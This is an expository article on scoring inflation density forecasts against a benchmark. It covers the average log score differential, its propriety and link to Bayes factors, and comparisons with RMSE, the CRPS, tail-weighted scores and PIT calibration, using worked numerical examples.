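# Scoring inflation density forecasts against a benchmark with the average log score, and why simple models can win at short horizons

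## Density forecasts, benchmarks and the average log score differential

A density forecast is an estimate of the probability distribution of a variable's possible future values (Tay and Wallis, 2000, *Density Forecasting*). Here the variable is the inflation rate in some future month or quarter. The average log score differential is one way to compare two such forecasts, perhaps one from a statistical model and one from a panel of experts, once the inflation figures are published. It measures how much more probability density a forecaster placed on the actual figures than a benchmark forecaster did, over many months or quarters.

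Most published forecasts are point forecasts, single numbers such as "3%". An interval forecast adds a range and the probability that the outcome will fall within it. A density forecast gives a full probability distribution, from which both can be calculated. In an example from *A brief survey of density forecasting in macroeconomics* (2015), the forecast for GDP growth over the next year is a normal distribution with mean 3% and standard deviation 0.5%. The point forecast is then 3%, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to about 4%, and the probability of growth below 2% is a little over 2%.

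In practice, density forecasts are often histograms. Every quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks professional forecasters to assign probabilities to 10 ranges of core PCE inflation (the rise in consumer spending prices, excluding food and energy). In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast for 2026 was 3.3%, the same as three months before. But the panel had raised its probability that the rate would be 3.0% or higher, a change that the medians alone don't show.

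A statistical model usually produces a smooth curve. The height of the curve at a given inflation rate is the density there, in probability per percentage point. If the height at 2% is 0.4, the forecast probability that inflation falls between 1.95% and 2.05% is about 4%.

### Which inflation rate, and how far ahead

Two definitions of inflation are common. If $P_t$ is the price index in quarter $t$, quarterly inflation at an annual rate is $400\ln(P_t/P_{t-1})$, and year-on-year inflation is $100\ln(P_t/P_{t-4})$. The year-on-year rate is the mean of the last four quarterly rates, so a price shock confined to one quarter moves it only one-fourth as much as it moves that quarter's rate.

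In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast of consumer price inflation for the current quarter jumped from 2.7% to 6.0% at an annual rate. The forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 over the fourth quarter of 2025 rose only from 2.6% to 3.5%. Each quarter makes up about a fourth of the year-on-year rate, so the 3.3-point jump accounts for about 0.8 of that 0.9-point rise. A density for the quarterly rate therefore has to be much wider than one for the year-on-year rate.

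The horizon, $h$, is the number of months or quarters between when a forecast is made and the period it is for. Papers count it slightly differently. *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models* (Clark and Ravazzolo, 2012) forecasts 1, 2, 4 and 8 quarters ahead. In the middle of a quarter, the latest GDP and price figures cover only the previous quarter, so its "1 quarter ahead" forecast is for the current quarter and its "2 quarters ahead" forecast is for the next one.

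### Forecasting out of sample

A model with enough coefficients can fit past inflation closely and still forecast badly. Economists therefore judge models out of sample. They estimate a model on data up to some date, forecast a later period, compare the forecast with the outcome, then move the date forward and repeat.

Expanding and rolling estimation windows differ in how much past data they keep. An expanding window adds the latest observation at each new estimation and keeps all the earlier ones. Clark and Ravazzolo start their US estimation sample in 1955 and issue their first forecast in the first quarter of 1985, so the sample grows from thirty years to more than fifty-five by the end, in 2011. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) uses the same scheme for US inflation and GDP growth. A rolling window has a constant length, so it drops the oldest observation when it adds a new one. Bernardi,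 Bianchi and Bianco (2023), in *Dynamic variable selection in high-dimensional predictive regressions*, use a 30-year rolling window for their constant-coefficient models. Once a period when inflation behaved differently has left the window, it no longer affects such a model's estimates, but the model is estimated on fewer data.

The number of forecasts to score depends on where the evaluation starts. For the euro area, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) sets aside the first 40% of a monthly sample from January 2001 to April 2025. That leaves 175 forecasts, which come from overlapping periods of a single history.

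Forecast evaluations also differ in which data they use, because statistical offices revise their figures, GDP above all. Clark and Ravazzolo use the output and price figures as they stood at each date, and take the second published estimate as the outcome. In a "pseudo-real-time" exercise, the researcher instead takes today's revised figures and leaves out everything after the forecast date. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) does this, with training data to the end of 1974 and densities up to eight quarters ahead. Using revised data probably does limited harm for inflation, because revisions cause serious difficulty for GDP growth and much less for inflation, according to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025).

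An autoregression (AR) predicts a series from its own past values; an AR(2) for inflation uses the last two. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series at once from the past values of all of them. Clark and Ravazzolo's VAR covers GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. The benchmark is the forecast against which researchers measure every other model's gain or loss, and it is often a plain AR.

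### The formula and its unit

Suppose that forecaster $i$ issued the density $p_{i,t}$ for inflation in period $t$, $h$ periods in advance, and that inflation turned out to be $y_t$. The log score is $\ln p_{i,t}(y_t)$, the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome, and higher scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. The score depends only on the density at the outcome, so unlike the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), it gives no credit for probability placed nearby.

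With $b$ for the benchmark and $N$ for the number of periods in the evaluation, the average log score differential is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\ln p_{i,t}(y_t) - \ln p_{b,t}(y_t)\right].$$

A positive value favours the forecaster over the benchmark. Bernardi and colleagues use the same name and formula, except that their printed divisor is two smaller than the number of terms in the sum. With their roughly one hundred quarters, this would inflate every value by about 2% without changing any sign or ranking.

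The unit is easier to grasp after undoing the logarithm. Write $r_t$ for the ratio of the two densities at the outcome, $p_{i,t}(y_t)/p_{b,t}(y_t)$. The formula averages $\ln r_t$, so

$$\exp(D_i) = (r_1 r_2 \cdots r_N)^{1/N},$$

which is the geometric mean of the ratios. A differential of +0.10 gives $\exp(0.10) \approx 1.105$: in a typical period the forecaster placed about 10.5% more density on the outcome than the benchmark did. "Typical" has to be read in the geometric sense. A forecaster with twice the benchmark's density in one quarter and half of it in the next ends up level.

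Small differentials add up over time. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the product of the ratios gives the ratio of the joint densities that the two forecasters assigned to the whole run of outcomes. With an average differential of +0.10 over 40 quarters, that product is $\exp(4)$, or about 55.

Some authors report the converted figure. *Fitting Dynamic Conditional Densities to Cross-Sectional Returns with Persistent Tail Intensities* (2026), a study of stock returns, reports $100\{\exp(D)-1\}$, a percentage. Others multiply the raw differential by 100 and call the result a percentage, which approximates the percentage difference well only when the differential is small. Clark and Ravazzolo describe a differential of 0.193 as about 19 percent, but the exact figure is 21%. They also report −71 percent for a forecast of unemployment, although a differential of −0.71 means about 51% less density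 on the outcome. Under this shorthand, a bad enough model could show a loss of more than 100%, even though a density cannot fall by more than 100%.

One reason to report the difference in log scores, rather than the log score itself, is that the level of the score depends on the units. Clark and Ravazzolo measure inflation as a quarterly rate. If they had multiplied it by four to get an annual rate, every density would have been four times as wide and a quarter as high, and every log score would have fallen by $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The benchmark's score would have fallen by the same amount, leaving the differential unchanged.

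The same quantity goes by other names, and not every author averages it or gives it the same sign:

- *A multi-country dynamic factor model with stochastic volatility* (2020), on euro area inflation, reports differences in "log predictive scores" against an AR(1) and sums over the evaluation period. A sum of 5 over 50 quarters is an average of 0.10.
- *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) has a "log predictive density ratio". The benchmark there is an equal-weight average of the forecasters in a European Central Bank survey.
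- *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020), which credits the log score to Good (1952), puts a minus sign in front, so that smaller is better and a good forecaster is one with "small surprises". Because the forecasts are histograms, the score uses the probability of the range into which inflation fell, in place of a density.

Researchers have used such scores to compare inflation forecasts since at least 2005, when Amisano and Giacomini's *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests* compared several models of US inflation out of sample. Their test uses a weighted average of the score differences, so a researcher can emphasize one region of the distribution, such as high inflation. Equal weights give the plain average above.

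### Two forecasters with the same point forecast

If a benchmark's density for inflation is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and a candidate's is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, both give a point forecast of 2%, but the candidate puts more probability close to 2%.

| Inflation turns out to be | Benchmark's density | Candidate's density | Benchmark's log score | Candidate's log score | Differential |
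|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.399 | 0.798 | −0.92 | −0.23 | +0.69 |
| 2.3 | 0.381 | 0.666 | −0.96 | −0.41 | +0.56 |
| 4.0 | 0.054 | 0.00027 | −2.92 | −8.23 | −5.31 |

When the outcome is 2.3, the candidate's density there is about 75% higher than the benchmark's, and the candidate gains 0.56 in log score. When the outcome is 4, it lies two standard deviations from the benchmark's mean but four from the candidate's, and the candidate loses 5.31, about 9.5 times the gain at 2.3. The average differential is therefore −0.03 over nine quarters at 2.3 and one at 4. With ten quarters at 2.3 and one at 4, it is +0.02.

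The two forecasters make the same point forecast in every quarter, so their errors are also the same. Over the ten quarters, the root mean squared error (RMSE), the usual measure of point forecast accuracy, is 0.69 for both, so it cannot be used to rank them.

For this pair, the differential in any one period is $\ln 2 - 1.5\,(y-2)^2$. The first term, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, is the most the candidate can gain in a single quarter, because the narrower curve is twice as high at its centre. The second term is the penalty for missing, and it has no limit. The two terms balance when inflation lands 0.68 points from 2%. Whether the narrow forecast was good therefore depends on how large the misses really are, and a short, calm evaluation period can give a misleading answer.

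Clark and Ravazzolo observe that after the calm decades before 2007, a model with a constant shock variance fitted to 1960–2005 would probably have given far too wide a density for GDP growth in 2006. The same model fitted to 1985–2008 would have been too narrow for 2009. Using British data, they also compared an AR whose shock variance moves over time with an AR whose variance is constant. For GDP growth eight quarters ahead, the differential was +0.272 in a sample ending in 2007, meaning that the moving-variance model put about 31% more density on the outcome. When they extended the evaluation to the end of 2010, which added a severe recession, the differential fell to −2.871. For the British price index, the moving variance improved the average score at every horizon, even with the recession included.

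### Two questions

A differential of, say, +0.10 can reflect several differences between forecasters at once. The forecasters in the example differ only in the width of the density, but real forecasters also differ in where they centre it and in how much probability they give to extreme outcomes. Luck also affects the differential, which can depend heavily on whether a rare shock fell inside the evaluation period.

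Small models often do well on this measure when forecasting inflation over the next few months or quarters, even though a model that uses only past inflation ignores wages, energy prices, interest rates and other things that presumably affect it. Bernardi and colleagues compared methods that choose among 229 predictors with an AR(2) whose coefficients and shock variance drift over time. The AR(2) was hard to beat on density forecasts, especially at short horizons. Central banks have also found naive point forecasts hard to beat. *Forecasting for monetary policy* attributes this to their robustness and to their being less prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data that don't recur.

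This is often the case, but not always. The only large method that Bernardi and colleagues found competitive on density forecasts was their own, and it also had smaller squared errors than the small models for most measures of inflation. Its advantage over the drifting AR(2) was not statistically significant one or two quarters ahead.

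## What the log score measures, and the case for and against it

Averaging the densities forecast at the outcomes, instead of their logarithms, would reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster believes that inflation will follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If she reports this, she can expect a density of about 0.28 at the outcome. If she reports a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, she can expect about 0.36, because outcomes near 2% are common enough for the higher density there to outweigh the lower density further away.

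Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this rule the linear score. They tried it on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure two days ahead, taking each forecast's mean and standard deviation from five runs of a weather model and multiplying the standard deviation by an adjustable factor. The runs agreed too closely. The root mean squared error was 1.55 times the typical spread, so a sensible factor had to be well above 1. But the average linear score was highest at a factor of 0.05, which implies near certainty.

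### Propriety

Taking logarithms removes the incentive to exaggerate. Let $q$ be the density that the forecaster believes and $p$ the density that she reports. By her own lights, the expected gain from reporting $p$ rather than $q$ is

$$E_q\left[\ln\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}\right] \le E_q\left[\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}-1\right] = \int_{q>0} p(y)\,dy - 1 \le 0.$$

The first step uses the inequality $\ln x \le x-1$, which holds with equality only at $x=1$. She therefore can't expect to gain by misreporting, and she expects the same score only if $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution, so the log score is strictly proper. *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2008) gives the proof in this form. The last step of the proof relies on the total probability under $p$ being one, which means that a density raised in one place must be lower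 in another.

In the example above, reporting a standard deviation of 0.5 when she believes 1 lowers her expected log score by 0.81.

### Distance from an unknown truth

The same inequality holds if $q$ is the true distribution of inflation instead of somebody's belief. The expected log score lost by forecasting with $p$ when $q$ is true is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$K(q,p)=\int q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy,$$

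which is zero if $p=q$ and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it for an inflation forecast, because nobody knows $q$. The difference between two divergences is another matter. Adding and subtracting $\ln q$ in the expected differential between forecaster $i$ and benchmark $b$ gives

$$E_q\left[\ln p_i(Y)-\ln p_b(Y)\right] = K(q,p_b)-K(q,p_i).$$

The terms in $\ln q$ alone cancel, so the average log score differential estimates how much closer the forecaster came to the true distribution than the benchmark did, using only the two forecasts and the outcomes. If the true distribution changes from quarter to quarter, the differential estimates the average of this difference across quarters.

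The comparison works even if both forecasts are wrong. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, assume that every model may be wrong and ask which is the best approximation. In the previous section's example, both forecasts are centred on 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 for the benchmark and 0.5 for the candidate. If inflation is really normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.6, the benchmark's divergence is 0.19 and the candidate's is 0.04, so the expected differential is +0.15. If the true standard deviation is 0.7, the divergences are 0.10 and 0.14, and the benchmark has a slightly higher expected score.

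The two forecasters tie when the true standard deviation is 0.68, which is nearer to the candidate's 0.5 than to the benchmark's 1, because overconfidence reduces the average log score more than caution does. When the true standard deviation is 1, a forecast with half that width loses 0.81 per quarter on average, and one with twice that width loses 0.32. Swapping the truth and the forecast thus changes the divergence, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

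Diks and colleagues note that the divergence stays the same under any one-to-one change of variable. This is a convenient property that many measures lack. A forecaster's density for next quarter's inflation implies a density for next quarter's price index, and the differential is the same whichever one a researcher scores.

### Locality and the likelihood

Many other scores are proper too, but the log score is also local, meaning that it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome. Bernardo argued for locality in 1979 on the ground that, once the true value is known, only the probability a scientist gave to a small interval around it should count. He showed that, under regularity conditions, every proper local score is the log score up to a change of scale and a term that doesn't depend on the forecast.

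*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives a short proof for densities. For a histogram, ordinary calculus is enough. Suppose the forecaster believes the probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_K$, reports $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and receives $s(p_k)$ if inflation falls in range $k$. She maximizes $\sum_k q_k\,s(p_k)$ subject to $\sum_k p_k=1$, which requires $q_k\,s'(p_k)$ to equal the same number $\lambda$ for every range. Honest reporting, $p_k=q_k$, must satisfy this condition whatever she believes, so $q_k\,s'(q_k)$ must always be equal across the ranges. With three or more ranges, that is possible only if $x\,s'(x)$ is a constant $a$. Integrating gives $s(x)=a\ln x+c$.

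The argument fails when there are only two ranges, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so several proper scores qualify. Other proper scores use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome as well as its height. Waghmare and Ziegel discuss one, the Hyvärinen score, which is popular in machine learning because it works for models whose densities are known only up to a constant.

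Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's locality principle debatable and point out that atmospheric scientists have long wanted scores that account for distance.

For anyone who compares statistical models, though, the log score has an advantage that follows from the rules of probability. The joint density that a model assigns to a run of outcomes is a product of one-step-ahead forecasts:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

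In a Bayesian model, each factor averages over the possible parameter values, weighted by their probability given the data up to $t-1$. The left-hand side is then the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models, and its logarithm is the sum of the one-step log scores. The difference between two such sums is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which Good called the weight of evidence. If both models are Bayesian, the ratio of about 55 from the previous section is a Bayes factor. Someone who was sure that one of the two models was true, and initially thought them equally likely, would now give the better one a probability of 98%.

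That last condition is strong, and when both models are wrong, the 98% is better read as confidence about which is closer to the truth. If the evaluation starts after a training period, the sum gives the Bayes factor for the later data only, conditional on the training data. The identity also holds only for one-step forecasts. Forecasts made four quarters ahead overlap, so multiplying their densities doesn't give a joint density.

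### What RMSE leaves out

For a normal forecast with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log score is

$$\ln p(y) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\ln\sigma-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is a constant. The second falls as the forecast density widens, whatever inflation turns out to be. The third penalizes the squared error of the point forecast, divided by the forecast variance. The last two terms equal −½ times the Dawid–Sebastiani score, $\ln\sigma^2+(y-m)^2/\sigma^2$, which some forecasters also apply to densities that aren't normal. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) treats it as a special case of the log score.

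RMSE uses only the numerator of the third term. In one situation this is enough. If two forecasters issue normal densities with the same constant $\sigma$, the average log score differential is

$$D_i=\frac{\text{MSE}_b-\text{MSE}_i}{2\sigma^2},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, so the ranking by log score and the ranking by RMSE always agree. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general condition: squared error is strictly proper only for a location family, a set of distributions with the same shape and width that differ in where they are centred. RMSE also suffices for a user who will only ever act on the central figure and whose losses grow with the square of the error.

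There is a second case in which the two measures line up, and it gives a useful exchange rate. Suppose that each forecaster uses a constant $\sigma$ that happens to equal his or her own RMSE over the evaluation period. The average score is then $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\ln(\text{RMSE})-\tfrac12$, and the differential reduces to

$$D_i=\ln\frac{\text{RMSE}_b}{\text{RMSE}_i}.$$

A differential of +0.10 is therefore worth as much as a cut in RMSE of about 9.5%.

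Real forecasters often fit neither case. Suppose the standard deviation of forecast errors is 0.5 in half the quarters and 1.5 in the other half. One forecaster always states the overall standard deviation, about 1.12. Another makes the same point forecasts but knows which kind of quarter is coming and adjusts the width. Their RMSEs are the same, but the second forecaster's expected differential is +0.26. The first forecaster would have to cut RMSE by more than a fifth to gain as much from better point forecasts. Stochastic volatility models are designed to achieve this kind of gain, though they have to estimate the changing variance, which the second forecaster knows.

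The two measures can also rank forecasts differently. Suppose the benchmark has an RMSE of 1 and a stated standard deviation of 1. A candidate with an RMSE of 0.9 and a stated standard deviation of 0.5 makes better point forecasts, but the differential is −0.43, which means it puts about 35% less density on the outcome in a typical quarter.

Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, presents proper scores as a way to extend model comparison to the uncertainty that forecasters state. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, observe that a central bank with an inflation target is concerned with the probability that inflation stays within a range. Two forecasters with the same RMSE may give very different probabilities for that range. The log score can also distinguish two densities that have the same mean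 and variance when one is skewed towards high inflation, which the Dawid–Sebastiani score can't do.

### Near misses and the CRPS

Critics of locality object that the log score gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. Suppose two panellists fill in a histogram, both give 30% to the range from 2.0% to 2.4%, and inflation turns out to be in that range. They get the same log score even if one spread the remaining 70% over the neighbouring ranges and the other put it all on deflation.

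The objection has less force in practice than this example suggests. Most inflation models produce smooth densities with a single peak, whose height at the outcome falls steadily as the outcome moves away from the centre. The squared error in the normal formula reflects this. The panellist who feared deflation will also score worse over time if deflation does not arrive and inflation lands in ranges to which he gave almost no probability. But the objection is fair over a few quarters, or when the densities have several peaks.

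The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) meets it. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that inflation will be at or below $x$. Once inflation is known to be $y$, the right answer for each threshold $x$ is 1 if $y\le x$ and 0 if not. The CRPS adds up the squared errors over all thresholds:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx = E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

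In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The score is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. Like inflation, it is in percentage points, and lower is better. For a point forecast, it reduces to the absolute error. It is also strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean.

For a normal forecast with $z=(y-m)/\sigma$, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form, which with lower values better is

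$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\left(2\Phi(z)-1\right)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For the benchmark and the candidate, it gives the following.

| Inflation turns out to be | Benchmark's CRPS | Candidate's CRPS | Candidate's gain in CRPS | Log score differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
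| 2.0 | 0.234 | 0.117 | +0.117 | +0.69 |
| 2.3 | 0.269 | 0.187 | +0.083 | +0.56 |
| 4.0 | 1.453 | 1.718 | −0.265 | −5.31 |

Under the CRPS, the candidate's miss at 4% cancels its gains from about three of the quarters at 2.3%, compared with nine or ten under the log score. Over nine quarters at 2.3% and one at 4%, the candidate's average CRPS is 0.340 against the benchmark's 0.388, so it wins clearly, whereas it lost narrowly on the log score.

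The log score and the CRPS would disagree more after a larger miss. If inflation came out at 6%, the log score differential would be −23.3, while the candidate's CRPS loss relative to the benchmark would be 0.28 points. That loss could never be larger, however far off the outcome was, because for distant outcomes each forecast's CRPS approaches the absolute error minus a constant that depends on the forecast's width.

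More quarters of data wouldn't settle this. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) makes the same point. Every proper score gives the true distribution the best expected score, but different scores penalise errors differently. For these two forecasters, if inflation is normal with mean 2, the narrow candidate has the better expected log score only when the true standard deviation is below 0.68, and the better expected CRPS when it is below 0.73. Between those values, the two scores would rank the forecasters differently even in a very long sample.

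### The penalty for surprises

The other well-known complaint is that the log score's penalty for a miss has no limit. If a forecaster assigns zero density to an outcome that then occurs, the score is minus infinity, and the average stays at minus infinity however good the later forecasts are. Forecasters who leave a range empty in a survey histogram take this risk.

Gneiting and Raftery's pressure forecasts show the effect on real data. To get the best average score, they had to multiply the standard deviation by 2.41 under the log score and by 1.62 under the CRPS. They trace the higher figure to a number of cases where the five runs agreed almost exactly, which made the stated standard deviation tiny. Only a large factor could prevent very poor log scores on those days, and it also widened the forecasts for every other day. Gneiting and Raftery find the CRPS less sensitive to such cases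 and recommend it as an attractive alternative.

Their other results are less one-sided. They also looked for the factor at which prediction intervals contained the outcome as often as they should, which was 1.78 for 50% intervals and 2.11 for 90% intervals. Both values lie between the factors obtained with the two scores, so by this standard the log score led to densities that were somewhat too wide and the CRPS to densities that were somewhat too narrow.

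The case for an unlimited penalty is that it reflects the probability the forecaster gave. If a model gives an event a probability of one in a million and the event happens, we should lose most of our confidence in the model, and the Bayes factor falls accordingly. Capping the penalty would also make the score improper. If a researcher dropped the worst 5% of scores before averaging, forecasters could safely ignore any outcome they thought less than 5% likely, and for inflation those outcomes are among the ones policymakers most want to hear about. For a survey histogram, a better remedy is to add a small probability to every range before scoring, using a rule fixed in advance and applied to all forecasters, or to use the CRPS.

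There is also no limit to how good the log score can get, which matters when the outcomes are rounded. If the published inflation rate has one decimal place, a forecaster could put tall, thin spikes of density at values such as 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, and score as high as she liked. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a forecasting competition in 2005. Scoring the probability of the whole interval that rounds to the published figure solves it.

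### Tails

Rare outcomes can move the average log score a lot, but the score is only partly reliable as a measure of how well a forecast describes the tails, the parts of the distribution far from the centre. It penalises tails that are too thin much more heavily than tails that are too fat.

The log score can be lenient toward a forecast that greatly overstates the probability of extreme inflation. Suppose a forecaster issues $p=0.999\,q+0.001\,r$, where $q$ is the true density and $r$ is any other density. Since $p$ is nowhere less than $0.999\,q$, the divergence $K(q,p)$ is at most $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001. Her expected total loss over a hundred quarters is therefore at most about 0.1, yet her probabilities for extreme inflation could be too high by any multiple. But if the true density has very fat tails and the forecast is normal, the divergence can be infinite.

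Other proper scores are no better at judging tails. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, under weak conditions, for any single proper score there are forecasts with the wrong kind of tail whose expected scores come arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends the analysis to collections of scores and concludes that proper scores do not help decide whether a forecast has the right tail behaviour.

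The log score can also fail to identify the better forecast in samples of ordinary size. Diks and colleagues generated artificial data from either a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the same variance and fatter tails, then tested whether they could identify the true distribution using the log score. With 500 observations, they identified it about 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. Evaluations of quarterly inflation forecasts rarely have even half that many observations.

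### Choosing between the scores

The log score and the CRPS also differ in how they treat changes in volatility, which matters for inflation because it was far more volatile in some decades than in others. Waghmare and Ziegel report a finding by Bolin and Wallin that the CRPS gives too much weight to observations from more dispersed distributions. Suppose a forecaster overstates the standard deviation by 20%. The log score penalty is about 0.03 whether the true standard deviation is 0.5 or 1.5. The CRPS penalty is three times as large in the volatile period as in the calm one, so an average over both periods mostly reflects the volatile one.

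| Purpose or circumstances | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the central figure matters, or all densities share one shape and width | RMSE | A density score would add nothing |
| Deciding which probability model the data support | Log score | One-step scores add up to the log Bayes factor |
| Calm and volatile periods should count alike | Log score | A proportional error in width costs the same in both |
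| Ruling out an event that then happens would be a serious failure | Log score | The penalty grows without limit |
| Histograms with empty ranges, or forecasts with no density | CRPS | It stays finite and uses only cumulative probabilities |
| Comparing density forecasts with point forecasts | CRPS | For a point forecast it equals the absolute error |
| A few odd observations should not decide the result | CRPS | Beyond a certain distance, a miss costs wide and narrow forecasts almost equally |

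Researchers can learn more about a model's densities by reporting both the log score and the CRPS. If a model beats the benchmark on CRPS but loses on log score, a likely cause is that its densities are usually well placed but too narrow for the occasional shock.

### Scoring only part of the distribution

Amisano and Giacomini's weighted test multiplies each log score by a weight $w(y_t)$ that depends on the outcome. If the weight is 1 when inflation is above 4% and 0 otherwise, only the high-inflation quarters count.

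Diks and colleagues showed that this weighting can favour the wrong forecaster. Going back to the proof of propriety and putting the weight in, the expected advantage of a density $p$ over the truth $q$ satisfies

$$E_q\left[w(Y)\ln\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}\right]\le\int w(y)\,p(y)\,dy-\int w(y)\,q(y)\,dy.$$

The right-hand side was at most zero without weights because both densities integrate to one. Once weights are added, it is positive whenever $p$ puts more probability on the chosen region than $q$ does, and the wrong forecast can then win.

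Suppose that inflation is normally distributed with mean 2% and standard deviation 1, and that one forecaster says so. An alarmist forecasts a mean of 4% with the same standard deviation. The alarmist's density is higher at every outcome above 3%. If the score counts only quarters with inflation above 4%, he beats the correct forecast in every one of them, by 2.75 on average. Quarters in which inflation was 2% have zero weight, so his errors there don't lower his score.

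Averaging the log scores only over quarters in which inflation turned out high causes the same problem as weighting the scores by the outcome. Choosing quarters by something known when the forecasts were made, such as oil prices at the time, doesn't cause this problem, because the forecasters could have taken it into account and the proof of propriety still applies to each forecast.

Diks and colleagues proposed two repairs. Let $A$ be the region of interest and $P(A)$ the probability that the forecaster gave it. The conditional likelihood score is

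$$\mathbf 1\{y\in A\}\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{P(A)}.$$

Dividing by $P(A)$ rescales the part of the density inside the region so that its total probability is one, so putting more probability on the region no longer raises the score. In the example, the truthful forecaster gave inflation above 4% a probability of 2.3% and the alarmist gave it 50%. After the division, the alarmist scores 0.34 lower on average than the truthful forecaster in high-inflation quarters.

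This score takes no account of how often inflation enters the region, however. A forecaster whose density had exactly the right shape above 4%, but who gave the region 50% instead of 2.3%, would tie with the truth. The censored likelihood score fixes that by counting the other quarters too:

$$\mathbf 1\{y\in A\}\,\ln p(y)+\mathbf 1\{y\notin A\}\,\ln\left(1-P(A)\right).$$

When inflation falls outside the region, the forecaster scores the log of the probability she gave to that outcome, and the shape of her density there makes no difference. The alarmist still gains in the rare quarters above 4%. But in every other quarter he scores $\ln 0.5$, about −0.69, against −0.02 for his rival, so his expected score is 0.59 per quarter lower than his rival's.

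To test the repairs, Diks and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 2,000 observations each from a normal distribution. They compared the true density with the fatter-tailed Student-t, looking only at outcomes more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The plain weighted score favoured the Student-t in almost every sample. Both new scores favoured the normal, and the censored score separated the two densities more clearly, as expected, since it uses more information.

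Diks and colleagues suggest that the region could be a central bank's target band for inflation instead of a tail. They also extend both scores to weights that rise or fall gradually, for users who have no exact threshold in mind. Threshold-weighted versions of the CRPS serve the same purpose. The earlier result about tails still applies to all of these scores, and they all leave fewer informative observations than the full log score.

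### Calibration

A forecaster can beat a benchmark by a wide margin and still be badly wrong. Suppose that inflation is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and that both forecasts are normal with the correct mean, but the benchmark has a standard deviation of 3 and the candidate has one of 2. The expected log score differential is +0.34, so the candidate puts about 40% more density on the outcome in a typical quarter. But its 95% interval runs from about −2% to 6% and would contain almost every outcome for centuries. The differential can be computed without knowing the true distribution because the term for that distribution cancels, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how far either forecast is from the truth.

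For that, economists use the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred:

$$z_t=F_t(y_t)=\int_{-\infty}^{y_t}p_t(u)\,du.$$

If the forecast is right, the PIT is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is because $z_t$ is at most $a$ exactly when inflation is at or below the forecast's $a$-quantile, and a correct forecast gives that event probability $a$. One outcome in ten should therefore fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution, and a forecast whose stated probabilities match actual frequencies in this way is called calibrated.

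A histogram of the PITs shows what kind of error a forecaster is making. In the example above, 82% of the candidate's PITs would lie between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with half for a calibrated forecaster, so the histogram would have a hump in the middle. Forecasts that are too narrow produce too many PITs near 0 and 1. If a forecaster states a standard deviation of 0.5 when the truth is 1, about 41% of outcomes fall outside the central 90% interval. A histogram that slopes upwards means that inflation tends to be higher than forecast.

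One-step-ahead PITs should also be independent. If a high PIT tends to follow a high PIT, the forecaster is failing to learn from recent errors. Mitchell and Hall explain that some dependence is normal at longer horizons, because consecutive forecasts overlap and the same shock affects several of them.

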